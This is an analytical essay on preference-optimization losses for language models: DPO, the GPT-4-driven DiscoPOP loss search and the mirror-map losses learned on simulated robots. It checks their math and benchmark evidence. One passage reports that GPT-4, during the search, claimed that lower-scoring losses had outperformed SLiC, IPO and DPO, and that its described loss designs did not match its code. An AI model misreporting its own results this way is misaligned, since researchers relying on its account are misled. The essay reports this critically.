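Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, and the trained model gives them −48 and −41. Then ρ = 2 − (−1) = 3. The trained model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer, but ρ measures only the change from the reference model. The two models are identical at the start of training, so ρ is 0 for every pair.

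The losses in this family all have the form f(βρ), averaged over pairs, where β is a positive constant. It comes from an older formulation in which the model maximises a reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. Under the best policy for that objective, the difference in reward between the two answers equals βρ. If people choose the better answer with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ is the sigmoid function, then σ(βρ) is the model's prediction of how likely they are to prefer the first answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises the negative logarithm of that prediction:

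f(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

With β = 0.05, ρ = 3 corresponds to a prediction of 54 per cent. A prediction of 90 per cent requires a ρ of about 44 at this β, but only about 4.4 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the model fit the preferences while staying closer to the reference model.

Other choices of f give other known methods. SLiC uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βρ), which pushes ρ up with constant force until it reaches 1/β (20 at β = 0.05). IPO uses a squared loss, which *Cal-DPO* (2024) gives as (ρ − 1/(2β))². At β = 0.05, this pulls ρ towards 10 from either side. Lu and colleagues print a simplified version, (βρ − 1)², with its minimum at 20, but the code they gave GPT-4 contains the version with its minimum at 10.

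*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that all three methods belong to one family, in which f can be any convex function, meaning one whose slope never decreases. The paper also found that different members of the family reach similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference model, although the best settings for each may differ. GPT-4 was not restricted to this family, and the DiscoPOP loss it wrote falls outside it.

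### About a hundred losses from GPT-4

The first prompt described the task and gave GPT-4 the code of four known losses with their scores. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a name and the code for a new loss. If the code failed a basic test, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. Otherwise the team used the loss to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.05 and the same settings as for DPO. They tested the model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of 10. They added the score to the conversation, and GPT-4 proposed the next loss.

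Each training run took about half an hour on eight GPUs, so training with the roughly 100 losses took about 400 GPU-hours. Sakana AI, the company where Lu worked, reports that Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 could also write suitable losses, but the team chose GPT-4 as the strongest available example. In a smaller trial on image classification, GPT-4 made worse proposals without the scores and could not refine them, which suggests that the scores guided the search.

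Evolution strategies and meta-gradients produce rules without explanations. GPT-4 gave a reason for every proposal, but the reasons in the published log are a poor guide to how the losses work. GPT-4 wrote that a loss scoring 7.709 had outperformed SLiC and IPO, which had scored higher, at 7.881 and 7.840. It also wrote that a loss scoring 7.738 had slightly outperformed DPO, which had scored 7.888. A third loss was meant to give less weight to older samples, but its code weights pairs by their position within a batch, which is unrelated to age.

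The table gives MT-Bench scores for seven of the discovered losses, selected by the team, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. "Exponential" means exp(−βρ).

| Loss | How it is built | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 |
| SLiC | Hinge | 7.881 | 10.67 ± 0.94 |
| DBAQL | Logistic and exponential, mixed by the variance of ρ in the batch | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 |
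| AQL | Logistic and hinge, mixed by ρ | 7.953 | 11.11 ± 0.96 |
| PADLL | 0.9 times logistic, halved if ρ is negative | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 |
| AQFL | Logistic and hinge, mixed by how far ρ is from a threshold computed from the batch | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 |
| CELL | Equal parts logistic and exponential | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 |
| DiscoPOP | Logistic and exponential, mixed by ρ | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 |
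| PFL | Half the logistic if the model finds the preferred answer more likely, otherwise twice the hinge | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 |

The losses' names don't always describe their code. DBAQL stands for Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss, but its code computes a quantile and never uses it. PFL leaves out β, which is like setting it to 1.

### How much the scores can show

DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven losses on MT-Bench. Its lead over DPO is 0.028, or about 4.5 points in total across 160 marks. The paper gives no error estimates for these scores, but the log allows a rough one because some candidates were almost identical to DPO. One replaces ρ with ρ − 0.1, which changes the gradient by about 0.25% at β = 0.05, yet it scored 7.709, compared with 7.888 for DPO. The loss that weights pairs by their position is also nearly DPO, because each GPU processed only two pairs at a time, with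 weights of 0.9 and 1. It scored 7.872. An official release of the same model trained with DPO scored 7.810.

These four scores have a standard deviation of about 0.08, nearly three times DiscoPOP's lead. If all 100 candidates were as good as DPO and the noise were that large, the expected best score would be about 8.02, higher than any in the table. Four scores are too few for a precise estimate, but the MT-Bench results alone give no good reason to think any of the seven is better than DPO. *EvoRank* (2026), which describes a similar search for ranking systems, recommends measuring the evaluation's noise before starting and using a held-out test to decide what counts as a discovery.

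DBAQL, the loss with the best MT-Bench score, did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks across the seven losses is only 0.32. DiscoPOP's AlpacaEval win rate was 13.21 per cent, compared with 11.23 for DPO, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The gap is clearer in the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. DiscoPOP scored 14.78 ± 0.67 on that measure and DPO scored 12.81 ± 0.66.

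The standard errors don't include differences between training runs, which may be just as large. The official DPO model reached a length-controlled rate of 14.73, almost the same as DiscoPOP's, while the team's own model trained with the same DPO loss scored 12.81. Against the untrained starting model, DiscoPOP had the best length-controlled rate in the comparison, at 65.18 per cent. However, the two DPO models differed by 3.5 points, almost twice DiscoPOP's lead over the better one.

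AlpacaEval also isn't a fully independent test of DiscoPOP, because Lu and colleagues chose which loss to promote after seeing these results. PADLL had higher win rates against GPT-4, but they write that they singled out DiscoPOP for its "unconventional properties and performance".

On the other tasks, the team trained new models. In summarising Reddit posts, DiscoPOP's summaries beat the human-preferred ones in 87.63 ± 1.10 per cent of comparisons, while DPO's did so in 88.27 ± 1.07 per cent, so there is no sign that DiscoPOP improved on DPO. In the last task, a small GPT-2 model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. For β between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP reached somewhat higher rewards than DPO at a smaller distance from the reference model. The team averaged these results over ten sets of generated reviews, so the variation between sets again comes from generation, not training.

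These results support the claim that DiscoPOP was competitive with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, but not Sakana AI's stronger claim that year that it was state of the art.

### A loss with a hump

DiscoPOP's formula is

f(βρ) = (1 − w) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w · exp(−βρ), with w = σ(βρ/τ) and τ = 0.05.

The weight w is close to 0 when ρ is well below zero, so the loss is then almost the same as DPO's. When ρ is well above zero, w is close to 1 and the loss is almost purely exponential. The paper first prints the formula with (w − 1) in place of (1 − w), which must be a mistake, because the loss would then fall without limit as the model shifted probability toward the rejected answer. The next line of the paper and GPT-4's code both have (1 − w).

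The values below are original calculations from the formula at β = 0.05. Later values for other β are also original calculations. The push is minus the slope of the loss, so a positive push raises ρ and a negative one lowers it.

| ρ | DiscoPOP loss | DPO loss | DiscoPOP push on ρ | DPO push on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | 0.974 | +0.031 | +0.031 |
| −2.5 | 0.786 | 0.758 | +0.003 | +0.027 |
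| 0 | 0.847 | 0.693 | −0.039 | +0.025 |
| 1.5 | 0.878 | 0.656 | +0.002 | +0.024 |
| 5 | 0.777 | 0.576 | +0.037 | +0.022 |
| 20 | 0.368 | 0.313 | +0.018 | +0.013 |

As ρ increases, DPO's loss falls steadily, while DiscoPOP's falls, rises between about ρ = −2.4 and ρ = 1.4, and then falls again. DiscoPOP's loss rises because the weights on its two parts change. At ρ = 0, the exponential part is 1 and the logistic part is 0.693. Raising ρ slightly lowers both, but it also shifts weight from the logistic part to the larger exponential part, and this shift raises the loss more than the lower values reduce it.

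Every pair starts at ρ = 0, so DiscoPOP's first gradient is exactly DPO's first gradient multiplied by −1.57. Training used AdamW, whose updates depend little on the gradient's overall size, so the first step is roughly a DPO step in reverse.

The paper mentions "negative gradients at the starting point ρ = 0", which is misleading because the gradient of the loss is positive there and the resulting change in ρ is negative. The paper's other figures are consistent with a positive gradient. Its appendix gives a local minimum of 0.786 at ρ = −2.37 and a local maximum of 0.878 at ρ = 1.44, so the loss must rise between them, and the vertical axis of its gradient plot extends to +0.04.

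The hump also reverses the usual interpretation of f. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one can expand any loss in this family around zero, where the slope sets how strongly training favours the preferred answer and the curvature sets how strongly it holds the model near the reference. In terms of βρ, the slope and curvature are −0.5 and 0.25 for DPO, and +0.78 and −4.4 for DiscoPOP. Near zero, DiscoPOP therefore favours the rejected answer and rewards moving away from the reference model.

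Non-convexity alone doesn't make a preference loss defective. *RePO* (2025) treats preference losses as convex stand-ins for the 0–1 loss, which counts the pairs in the wrong order and is not convex. *DPO Unchained* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a preference loss doesn't need to be convex. But DiscoPOP's loss has a hump, where it rises as a pair moves towards the right order, and the 0–1 loss never rises in this way. A general defence of non-convex losses therefore doesn't by itself justify the hump.

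### How a model gets past the hump

About 92 per cent of the training pairs in the film-review task were above the hump when the team examined them. Training therefore can't usually lower every pair to ρ = −2.4 and leave it there, as it would if all the pairs stayed close to ρ = 0.

One likely reason is that the values of ρ spread out. An answer can be hundreds of words long, and ρ adds up changes over all of them, so a small change to the model can move different pairs by several units in different directions. Only pairs on the hump push ρ down, while those on either side of it push ρ up. If all pairs respond to the shared weights in the same way, the average push depends on how widely their ρ values are spread. An even spread between −2.5 and 2.5 gives an average push of −0.015, towards the rejected answers, while an even spread between −5 and 5 gives +0.005, towards the preferred ones.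 The sign changes at a spread of about ±4.2.

If this account is right, some pairs could remain behind the hump even after successful training. The paper's training curves are consistent with this. Of the four losses compared there, DiscoPOP least often ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one in held-out pairs, although it scored slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench.

The width of the hump depends on β. Because the formula contains ρ only in the product βρ, the loss rises from ρ = −0.119/β to ρ = 0.072/β:

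| β | Hump from | to | Spread needed for an upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.7 | ±2.1 |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | ±4.2 |
| 0.025 | −4.7 | 2.9 | ±8.3 |
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | ±21 |

This helps explain a failure in the film-review task. At β = 0.01, the trained model wrote mostly negative reviews and received a reward of about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspected that the model was stuck in the local minimum on the left, and the calculation supports this. At β = 0.05, a pair at the minimum has ρ = −2.4, so the odds of the rejected answer against the preferred one have risen about elevenfold. At β = 0.01, the minimum is at −11.9, so the odds have risen about 140,000-fold. A model stuck there would be much more likely to write negative reviews than positive ones, as this one was. Confirming this explanation would require the values of ρ from the failed run.

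The team's rewrite of GPT-4's loss may have caused the failure. In GPT-4's code the weight is σ(ρ), without β. The team changed it to σ(βρ/τ) so that β would only scale the input and not change the shape of the loss. The two versions are identical at β = 0.05, the value used in the search, but the film-review experiment used the rewritten one. With GPT-4's version at β = 0.01, the hump would run from −4.1 to 3.4, well under half as wide as in the rewritten version. With β above about 0.10, GPT-4's version would first push the model towards the preferred answer. Training GPT-2 with the original code at β = 0.01 would show whether the rewrite caused the failure.

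GPT-4 wrote the code for DiscoPOP, but people changed how the loss depends on β and chose it from the list. This qualifies the claim in Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* that a language model discovered and wrote DiscoPOP entirely by itself.

### The collapse at large β

The failure was different at β = 2.5 and β = 5, where the loss spiked and the model's outputs then became NaN ("not a number"). A wide hump can't be the cause, because at β = 2.5 the hump covers only ρ from −0.05 to 0.03, and almost any update will move ρ past it.

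The slope on the hump is never more than about 0.82β, while DPO's slope approaches β for badly misordered pairs. The hump therefore doesn't produce larger gradients than DPO can, although Lu and colleagues suggest that the gradient in the non-convex part may be too large and that limiting gradients could help.

Numerical overflow is another possible cause. The loss includes the product of w and exp(−βρ), which should vanish when ρ is very negative because w is then practically zero. However, the usual number formats can't hold a value above about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and exp(−βρ) passes that limit when βρ falls below about −89. The program then multiplies zero by infinity, which gives NaN. This happens near ρ = −35 for β = 2.5 and near −18 for β = 5, values that a bad update might reach. At β = 0.05, ρ would have to fall to −1,770. Just before the overflow, the loss on such a pair is about 89, which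 would look like a spike.

This explanation fits the reported sequence of events but remains untested. One test would be to cap the exponent before computing exp(−βρ), which would prevent the overflow and leave the loss unchanged wherever it matters. If training still collapsed, something else would be the cause. The published reward comparison stops at β = 1 for every loss, so it doesn't show whether DPO remains stable at β = 2.5.

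### The explanations in the paper

Compared with DPO's logistic loss, the exponential part of DiscoPOP gives the most extra weight to pairs that the model has only just put in the right order. The ratio of the exponential loss's gradient to the logistic loss's gradient is 1 + exp(−βρ). At β = 0.05, this ratio is 1.78 at ρ = 5, 1.37 at ρ = 20 and 1.05 at ρ = 60, so the two losses become more alike as the difference grows. Lu and colleagues suggest the opposite in one of their explanations for why DiscoPOP works, which is that the exponential part dominates when ρ is large and so emphasises large differences more strongly.

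They also suggest that the hump might introduce useful randomness or a curriculum, meaning an order in which the model learns the pairs. A curriculum is conceivable, because the shared weights would carry pairs over the hump if they resemble many others, while unusual pairs would stay behind. But the paper contains no test of either idea. One test would be to flatten the hump, so that the loss stays level between −2.4 and 1.4 instead of rising, and then train new models. If they did as well as models trained with the original loss, the reversed push would be unnecessary.

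The appendix tests a different hypothesis, that pairs on the hump tend to have unreliable labels. In the film-review data, a separate classifier gave each answer a sentiment score. The scores of the two answers differed by 0.98 on average in the 1.35 per cent of training pairs that fell on the hump, and by 3.9 in all other pairs. The team concludes that the answers in pairs on the hump are harder to tell apart and that these pairs are more likely to be mislabelled.

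The full results weaken that conclusion. The paper gives an average difference of 4.09 for pairs below the hump and 1.14 for pairs above it, but the two numbers appear to be swapped. About 6 per cent of pairs are below the hump and 92 per cent above, and only swapping the numbers gives the overall average of 3.9. With that correction, the difference is 1.14 below the hump and 0.98 on it, so these two groups are similar to each other and differ from the pairs above, at 4.09. A simpler reading is that ambiguous pairs are hard to learn and end with a low ρ. The same could happen under DPO, which has no hump, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

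The idea that pairs get caught on the hump also has a problem, because a loss can trap a pair only at a minimum, and the minimum is at the hump's left edge. A pair between the edges is still moving down the slope. The appendix also labels the edges, −2.37 and 1.44, as values of βρ, but they are values of ρ at β = 0.05. If the team sorted the pairs by βρ, its limits were twenty times too wide.

### Two near-controls from the same search

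CELL, another of the discovered losses, mixes the same logistic and exponential losses as DiscoPOP, but always in equal parts, so it has no hump. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 10.27 per cent, compared with 13.21 per cent for DiscoPOP, which suggests that DiscoPOP's changing weight matters.

PADLL has a changing weight but no reversed push. Its loss is 0.9 times DPO's when ρ is zero or more and 0.45 times DPO's when ρ is negative. Its plot also rises near zero, because the loss jumps from 0.31 to 0.62 at ρ = 0. The jump adds nothing to the gradient, so the push always favours the preferred answer. PADLL did at least as well as DiscoPOP on AlpacaEval, so a reversed push isn't needed for a good score there.

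Compared with DPO, PADLL and DiscoPOP also both give less weight to pairs in the wrong order relative to pairs in the right order. The ratios below measure this by dividing each loss's push at ρ = −10 by its push at ρ = 10. They are original calculations at the settings of the search, and are approximate for DBAQL and AQFL, which depend on the whole batch.

| Loss | Push at ρ = −10 divided by push at ρ = 10 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) |
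|---|---|---|
| PFL | over 1,000 | 10.67 |
| CELL | 2.3 | 12.26 |
| DBAQL | 1.7 | 11.41 |
| DPO | 1.6 | 12.81 |
| DiscoPOP | 1.0 | 14.78 |
| SLiC | 1.0 | 13.16 |
| AQFL | 0.9 | 15.55 |
| PADLL | 0.8 | 14.89 |
| AQL | 0.8 | 13.63 |

All five losses with a ratio of about 1 or less did better than the four with higher ratios. Wrong labels could explain this, because a mislabelled pair is likely to stay in the "wrong" order and a loss with a low ratio gives it less influence. GPT-4 gave a similar reason when it proposed PADLL, writing that badly mismatched pairs could be outliers or errors.

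The pattern is only a hypothesis, since it comes from looking at the results afterwards, with one training run per loss. The official DPO model, at 14.73, doesn't fit it, and neither do the summarisation results, where DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate against human-preferred summaries (82.82 per cent) and SLiC the lowest (63.41 per cent). A direct test would be to train with DPO's loss multiplied by about 0.6 for pairs with negative ρ, which would keep DiscoPOP's ratio but leave out its hump and exponential part. If models trained this way matched DiscoPOP over several runs, the weighting would be a sufficient explanation.

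Later theory gives a reason to examine the weighting. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) analyses a broad family of losses and finds that the choice of function determines which samples training prioritizes. It also reports that members of this family consistently outperform earlier DPO variants.

### Later comparisons of preference losses

Experiments since 2024 suggest that a ranking of losses based on one model and one dataset may not hold for others. Lu and colleagues found that DPO and SLiC scored similarly on AlpacaEval. But *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reprints earlier results for Llama-3-8B in which the length-controlled win rates were 48.2 per cent for DPO, 46.8 for IPO and 33.9 for SLiC. That comparison doesn't include DiscoPOP. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026)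 reports that several DPO variants gave no consistent gains over SimPO, a hand-written loss without a reference model, and were often more sensitive to their settings.

Sensitivity to settings matters particularly for DiscoPOP because the search tried every loss at β = 0.05 with settings chosen for DPO. Tang and colleagues had found that the best settings can differ between losses, so a fair comparison would tune β and the learning rate for each loss and repeat training with several random seeds. This could be done with TRL, a widely used training library whose documentation, in a copy hosted by Mintlify, lists DiscoPOP among its loss options.

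Other groups have also searched for preference losses. *AutoPref* (2026) uses a language model to write them for combinatorial optimisation problems. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) evolves the parameters of a loss on simulated robots, where a training run needs little enough compute to repeat many times, and transfers the result to language models.

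## Mirror preference optimization: losses learned on simulated robots

The language-model scores in the DiscoPOP search were too noisy to rank its candidate losses. Alfano and colleagues instead searched first on simulated robots, where training takes less compute and they knew the true reward, and then moved to a language model. They first released the study as *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization* and published it at NeurIPS 2025 as *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*. Their explanation is that a good loss keeps widening the gap between two answers after the model has ranked them correctly. The robot experiments support this fairly well, but the language-model experiment mostly tests one particular loss.

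### What a mirror map does

In the objective behind DPO, mirror preference optimization replaces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with a more general penalty, defined by a mirror map h. A mirror map is a strictly convex function of a probability distribution. If one draws the tangent to h at the reference policy, the penalty is the height of h above the tangent at the new policy:

D_h(π, π_ref) = h(π) − h(π_ref) − ∇h(π_ref) · (π − π_ref).

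This quantity, the Bregman divergence, is zero when the policies are equal and grows fastest where h curves most.

Suppose a model can give three answers, with reference probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and new probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If h is the negative entropy, Σ p log p, the penalty is the KL divergence, 0.042. About 0.031 of this comes from the answer that fell from 0.2 to 0.1, because negative entropy curves more at low probabilities. If h is half the sum of squares, ½Σp², the penalty is half the squared distance, 0.01, and the two changed answers contribute equally.

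### Learned maps for ordinary reinforcement learning

The same penalty can serve as a drift function, which keeps a reinforcement learning agent close to its previous policy. In *Learning mirror maps in policy mirror descent* (2024), Alfano, Towers and colleagues used evolution strategies to learn h for this purpose. For agents with neural networks, they used a method from *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023), in which h determines how an agent turns action scores into probabilities. If h is negative entropy, scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 become the softmax probabilities 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. If h is half the sum of squares, they become 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

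All the maps learned for neural-network agents also gave the worst actions zero probability, even when the scores were not far apart. Alfano, Towers and their co-authors suggest that this saves the agent from wasting experience on bad actions. On Space Invaders, the learned map's average return was 170, compared with 82 for negative entropy, and on Asterix it was 30.2, compared with 17.8. But ruling out actions can stop an agent from exploring. The map learned on Space Invaders scored only 4.4 on Asterix and 22.3 on Freeway, where negative entropy scored 53.7. Lost exploration could explain these low scores, though the paper doesn't test that.

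Alfano and colleagues could compare their results with theory in small grid worlds, where they could compute true values. One theorem bounds how far the agent can end up from the optimum, and the bound rises with the error in the agent's value estimates. This bound didn't predict which map was best, because the learned map had the largest errors but the highest final returns. Another bound, on how much the return can drop in one update, fitted the results better. It allows larger drops when the policy changes more, and the learned map made the smallest early changes and had the fewest drops.

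### From a map to a preference loss

Let m(p) be the slope of h with respect to one answer's probability p. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. The quantity r(y) − β · (m(π(y)) − m(π_ref(y))) must therefore be the same for every answer y, where r(y) is the reward. Subtracting it for the two answers in a pair gives

r(preferred) − r(rejected) = β · [ m(π(preferred)) − m(π_ref(preferred)) − m(π(rejected)) + m(π_ref(rejected)) ].

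The predicted preference and the loss then follow from this difference as in DPO. For negative entropy, m(p) = log p + 1. The 1s cancel, so the bracket becomes the log-ratio difference ρ and the result is exactly DPO.

Take the first answer above as preferred and the second as rejected, with β = 1:

| | Negative entropy | Half the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| m(p), without constants | log p | p |
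| Preferred answer, 0.4 to 0.5 | +0.223 | +0.1 |
| Rejected answer, 0.2 to 0.1 | −0.693 | −0.1 |
| Difference in implied reward | 0.916 | 0.2 |
| Predicted preference | 71% | 55% |
| Loss | 0.336 | 0.598 |
| Difference if all four probabilities were 100 times smaller | 0.916 | 0.002 |

The last row shows why few maps are practical for language models. The probability of a whole answer can easily be e⁻⁴⁰, and at that probability the squared map would give almost no training signal. The squared map also falls outside Alfano and colleagues' theorem, which requires m(p) to go to negative infinity as p approaches zero, as the logarithm does.

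Their search covered two families of losses. One keeps the reference model, as DPO does, and follows a stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent imitates the preferred examples. The other merges the two stages. It treats the reference policy as uniform, so the reference terms cancel, and maximises

ψ(π(preferred)) + λ · g( m(π(preferred)) − m(π(rejected)) ).

The first term rewards imitation of the preferred example, and the second widens the gap between the preferred and rejected examples. If ψ and m are logarithms and g is the logarithm of the sigmoid, the result is CPO, a hand-written method. Replacing m with log(p/(1 − p)) gives ORPO, another hand-written method. Small neural networks with non-negative weights represent ψ, m and g, so each function can only increase with its input.

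### Robots, datasets and search

In the main task, a simulated four-legged ant that already runs well must learn to run without using one leg. The original ant scores 1,700 on this task, and a target ant trained for it scores 3,900. Each dataset has 1,280 pairs of recorded runs, and a simulated judge picks a winner in each pair according to the true reward, with some randomness. Alfano and colleagues made three kinds of dataset:

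- In the clean data, each pair has one run by the original ant and one by the target ant.
- In the noisy data, the pairs are the same but 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels are flipped.
- In the mixed-quality data, each run comes from either ant at random, so about a quarter of the pairs compare two runs by the original ant.

Label noise and mixed quality cause different problems. In mixed-quality data the labels are mostly right, but in a quarter of the pairs even the winner is a bad example to imitate. The scores for pure imitation fit this explanation, at 2,344 on mixed-quality data and 2,345 with 20 per cent of labels flipped. For a hopping robot trained from scratch, mixed-quality data lowered DPO's score from 1,796 to 458.

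The outer loop used evolution strategies and scored each loss by the true reward of the ant trained with it. It tried 256 candidates in each of 256 generations, about 65,000 in all. The team ran a separate search for each kind of data and tuned the settings of each hand-written method on each dataset. The table gives average scores and standard errors over 25 trained agents. All three learned losses come from the family that merges the two stages.

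| Loss | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,287 ± 62 | 2,344 ± 40 | 2,733 ± 45 | 2,049 ± 33 |
| DPO | 3,528 ± 58 | 2,766 ± 89 | 3,082 ± 80 | 1,519 ± 140 |
| CPO | 3,450 ± 55 | 2,322 ± 208 | 2,967 ± 58 | 2,000 ± 35 |
| SimPO | 3,683 ± 78 | 3,117 ± 185 | 2,314 ± 752 | −3,828 ± 341 |
| Learned on 10% flipped, g fixed | 3,789 ± 60 | 3,210 ± 60 | 3,813 ± 47 | 3,279 ± 83 |
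| Learned on mixed quality, g learned | 3,560 ± 333 | 3,627 ± 79 | 3,371 ± 410 | 2,681 ± 251 |
| Learned on 30% flipped, g learned | 3,931 ± 69 | 3,244 ± 55 | 3,834 ± 82 | 3,417 ± 82 |

These gains are much larger than the standard errors, unlike DiscoPOP's lead over DPO on MT-Bench. The loss learned with 30 per cent of labels flipped also beat every hand-written method on clean data, so its advantage isn't limited to noisy data.

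### Where the improvement comes from

The mirror map contributed little that was new. With g fixed as the logarithm of the sigmoid, the search found a variant of CPO in the merged family and DPO in the other, both of which use the ordinary logarithm for m. The search found new kinds of loss only when g was learned.

A learned g seems to matter more for mixed-quality data than for noisy data. On mixed-quality data, the best loss with a learned g scored 417 points more than the best with a fixed g, a lead of about four standard errors. On noisy data, with 30 per cent of labels flipped, the lead was 138 points, only slightly more than one standard error.

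Most of the improvement on noisy data therefore came from a loss that Alfano and colleagues describe as CPO with different weights. This is puzzling because their tuned CPO scored only 2,000, while the variant scored 3,279. Either their tuning covered too narrow a range or the learned functions differ from CPO in a way they don't describe. Training new ants using the plain CPO formula with the weights taken from the learned loss would show which explanation is right.

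The paper's account of the weights also seems to be reversed. It reports that the search gave imitation a low weight on noisy data and a high weight on mixed-quality data, and concludes that imitation helps against noise, but those weights would show the opposite. The scores suggest that the conclusion is right and the description of the weights is wrong. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the fixed-g loss found on mixed-quality data collapsed to a score of −3,967, much like SimPO, which has no imitation term.

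### What the learned losses do differently

Alfano and colleagues plotted the size of each loss's gradient for different probabilities of the winning and losing runs. The gradients of ORPO and SimPO are largest when the agent gives the losing run the higher probability, and they almost vanish once the winning run is more probable. The gradients of the two losses with a learned g grow as the winning run's lead increases. When the losing run is more probable, the loss learned on mixed-quality data also has a large gradient, while the one learned on noisy data relies on its imitation term.

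The noisy-data loss fits an explanation suggested for several losses in the DiscoPOP search, which is that pairs the model ranks opposite to their labels are often mislabelled and should get less weight. When the labels are correct, such pairs show what the agent still has to learn.

The paper's appendix also gives simplified formulas for the two losses. With Δ = log π(preferred) − log π(rejected), the preference part is 1.7Δ + 0.33Δ² + 0.36Δ³ for mixed-quality data and max(1.39Δ², 0.12Δ) for data with 30 per cent of labels flipped. The table gives the slopes of these terms, calculated here, where a positive slope widens the winner's lead:

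| Preference term | Δ = −1 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Learned on mixed quality | 2.1 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Learned on 30% flipped, as printed | −2.8 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Learned on 30% flipped, square only for positive Δ | 0 | 2.8 | 8.3 |

As printed, the noisy-data formula would push a wrongly ordered pair further in the wrong direction. This contradicts the plot's description and can't come from an increasing g. The learned network's building blocks include a square that is zero for negative inputs, and using it in the formula makes the slope at Δ = −1 zero, as described. The printed formula probably omits this detail by mistake. The appendix gives no scores for agents trained with either formula, so neither has passed the test that the formula for LPO passed.

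The plots also show training pairs, and under ORPO and SimPO the losing runs keep a higher probability. Alfano and colleagues write that this lowers performance, but the plots show only that the two occur together. Better evidence comes from a variant of SLiC-HF, a hand-written method that includes an imitation term and stops widening the gap at a fixed limit. Removing the limit gives a loss with a constant push, which they call Linear Preference Optimization. This change raised the score from 3,255 to 3,774 on clean data, from 2,478 to 2,841 on mixed-quality data and from 2,329 to 3,617 with 10 per cent of labels flipped. The comparison changes little except the limit, so it supports the idea that agents benefit from continued pushing, though it doesn't show that the push should grow. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the constant push scored 1,569, less than imitation alone.

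### A loss for language models

The latest version of the study reports that the discovered losses themselves did poorly on language models. The simplified formulas suggest a possible reason. At Δ = 10, the mixed-quality formula has a slope of about 116, while the imitation term has a weight of only 0.82. A model could then keep widening the gap between the two answers by making the rejected one less likely, even if the preferred one also became less likely. In the robot experiments, a cap on gradient size limited the effect of such steep slopes.

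In a revision of the study, Alfano and colleagues used its main insight to design a loss by hand, called Constrained Linear Preference Optimization (CoLPO). It combines imitation with a constant push on Δ. Once the preferred answer is ahead, the push continues only while that answer's log-probability is above a threshold, set to −1, and it ends when Δ reaches 5. The threshold is meant to stop the model from widening the gap by lowering the probabilities of both answers.

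They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model for three passes over a dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs. Another language model, Llama 3.3, then compared its answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval:

| Loss | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 16.77 ± 1.32 | 13.18 ± 0.28 | 3,016 |
| ORPO | 24.47 ± 1.52 | 19.25 ± 0.29 | 1,679 |
| CPO | 25.96 ± 1.54 | 21.07 ± 0.25 | 1,623 |
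| CoLPO | 31.94 ± 1.65 | 24.01 ± 0.21 | 2,391 |

CoLPO's lead over CPO is about 2.6 standard errors in the plain win rate and about nine in the length-controlled win rate. As with DiscoPOP, these errors don't seem to include differences between training runs. The two DPO models in the DiscoPOP evaluation differed by 1.9 points, so a lead of 2.9 points is encouraging but not conclusive. All four losses used the same learning rate and β of 0.5, which may have suited some better than others. The table omits DPO and SimPO.

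### Does the result support the explanation?

The experiment shows that CoLPO can do well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the continued push, because CoLPO differs from CPO and ORPO in the shape of its push, the point where the push stops and the threshold. CoLPO also leaves out the most distinctive feature of the learned losses, a push that grows with the lead.

SLiC-HF is the closest to a control, and its result does not fit the explanation well. It has an imitation term and used the same limit of 5, so it also keeps widening the gap between the two answers after ranking them correctly, yet it came last. The threshold may therefore matter more than the continued widening. But the two limits may not be equivalent, because SLiC-HF uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while CoLPO's reported values look like averages per token. A gap of 5 is small for a whole answer but very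 large for a per-token average.

Alfano and colleagues also report log-probabilities from the last training batch. They were −1.17 for preferred answers and −11.38 for rejected ones under CoLPO, compared with −0.61 and −2.98 under ORPO. As intended, CoLPO produced a wider gap than ORPO, 10.2 compared with 2.4, but this doesn't show that the wider gap improved the answers. Preferred answers were also less likely under CoLPO than under ORPO, despite a threshold meant to protect them.

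A direct test would be to train several CoLPO models that differ only in the limit on Δ, for example 0, 1, 5 and 20, and repeat the series without the threshold. If win rates rose with the limit in both series, the continued push would explain the gain. If they rose only with the threshold in place, the explanation would need both the push and the threshold. If the limit made no difference, CoLPO's advantage would have to come from something else.

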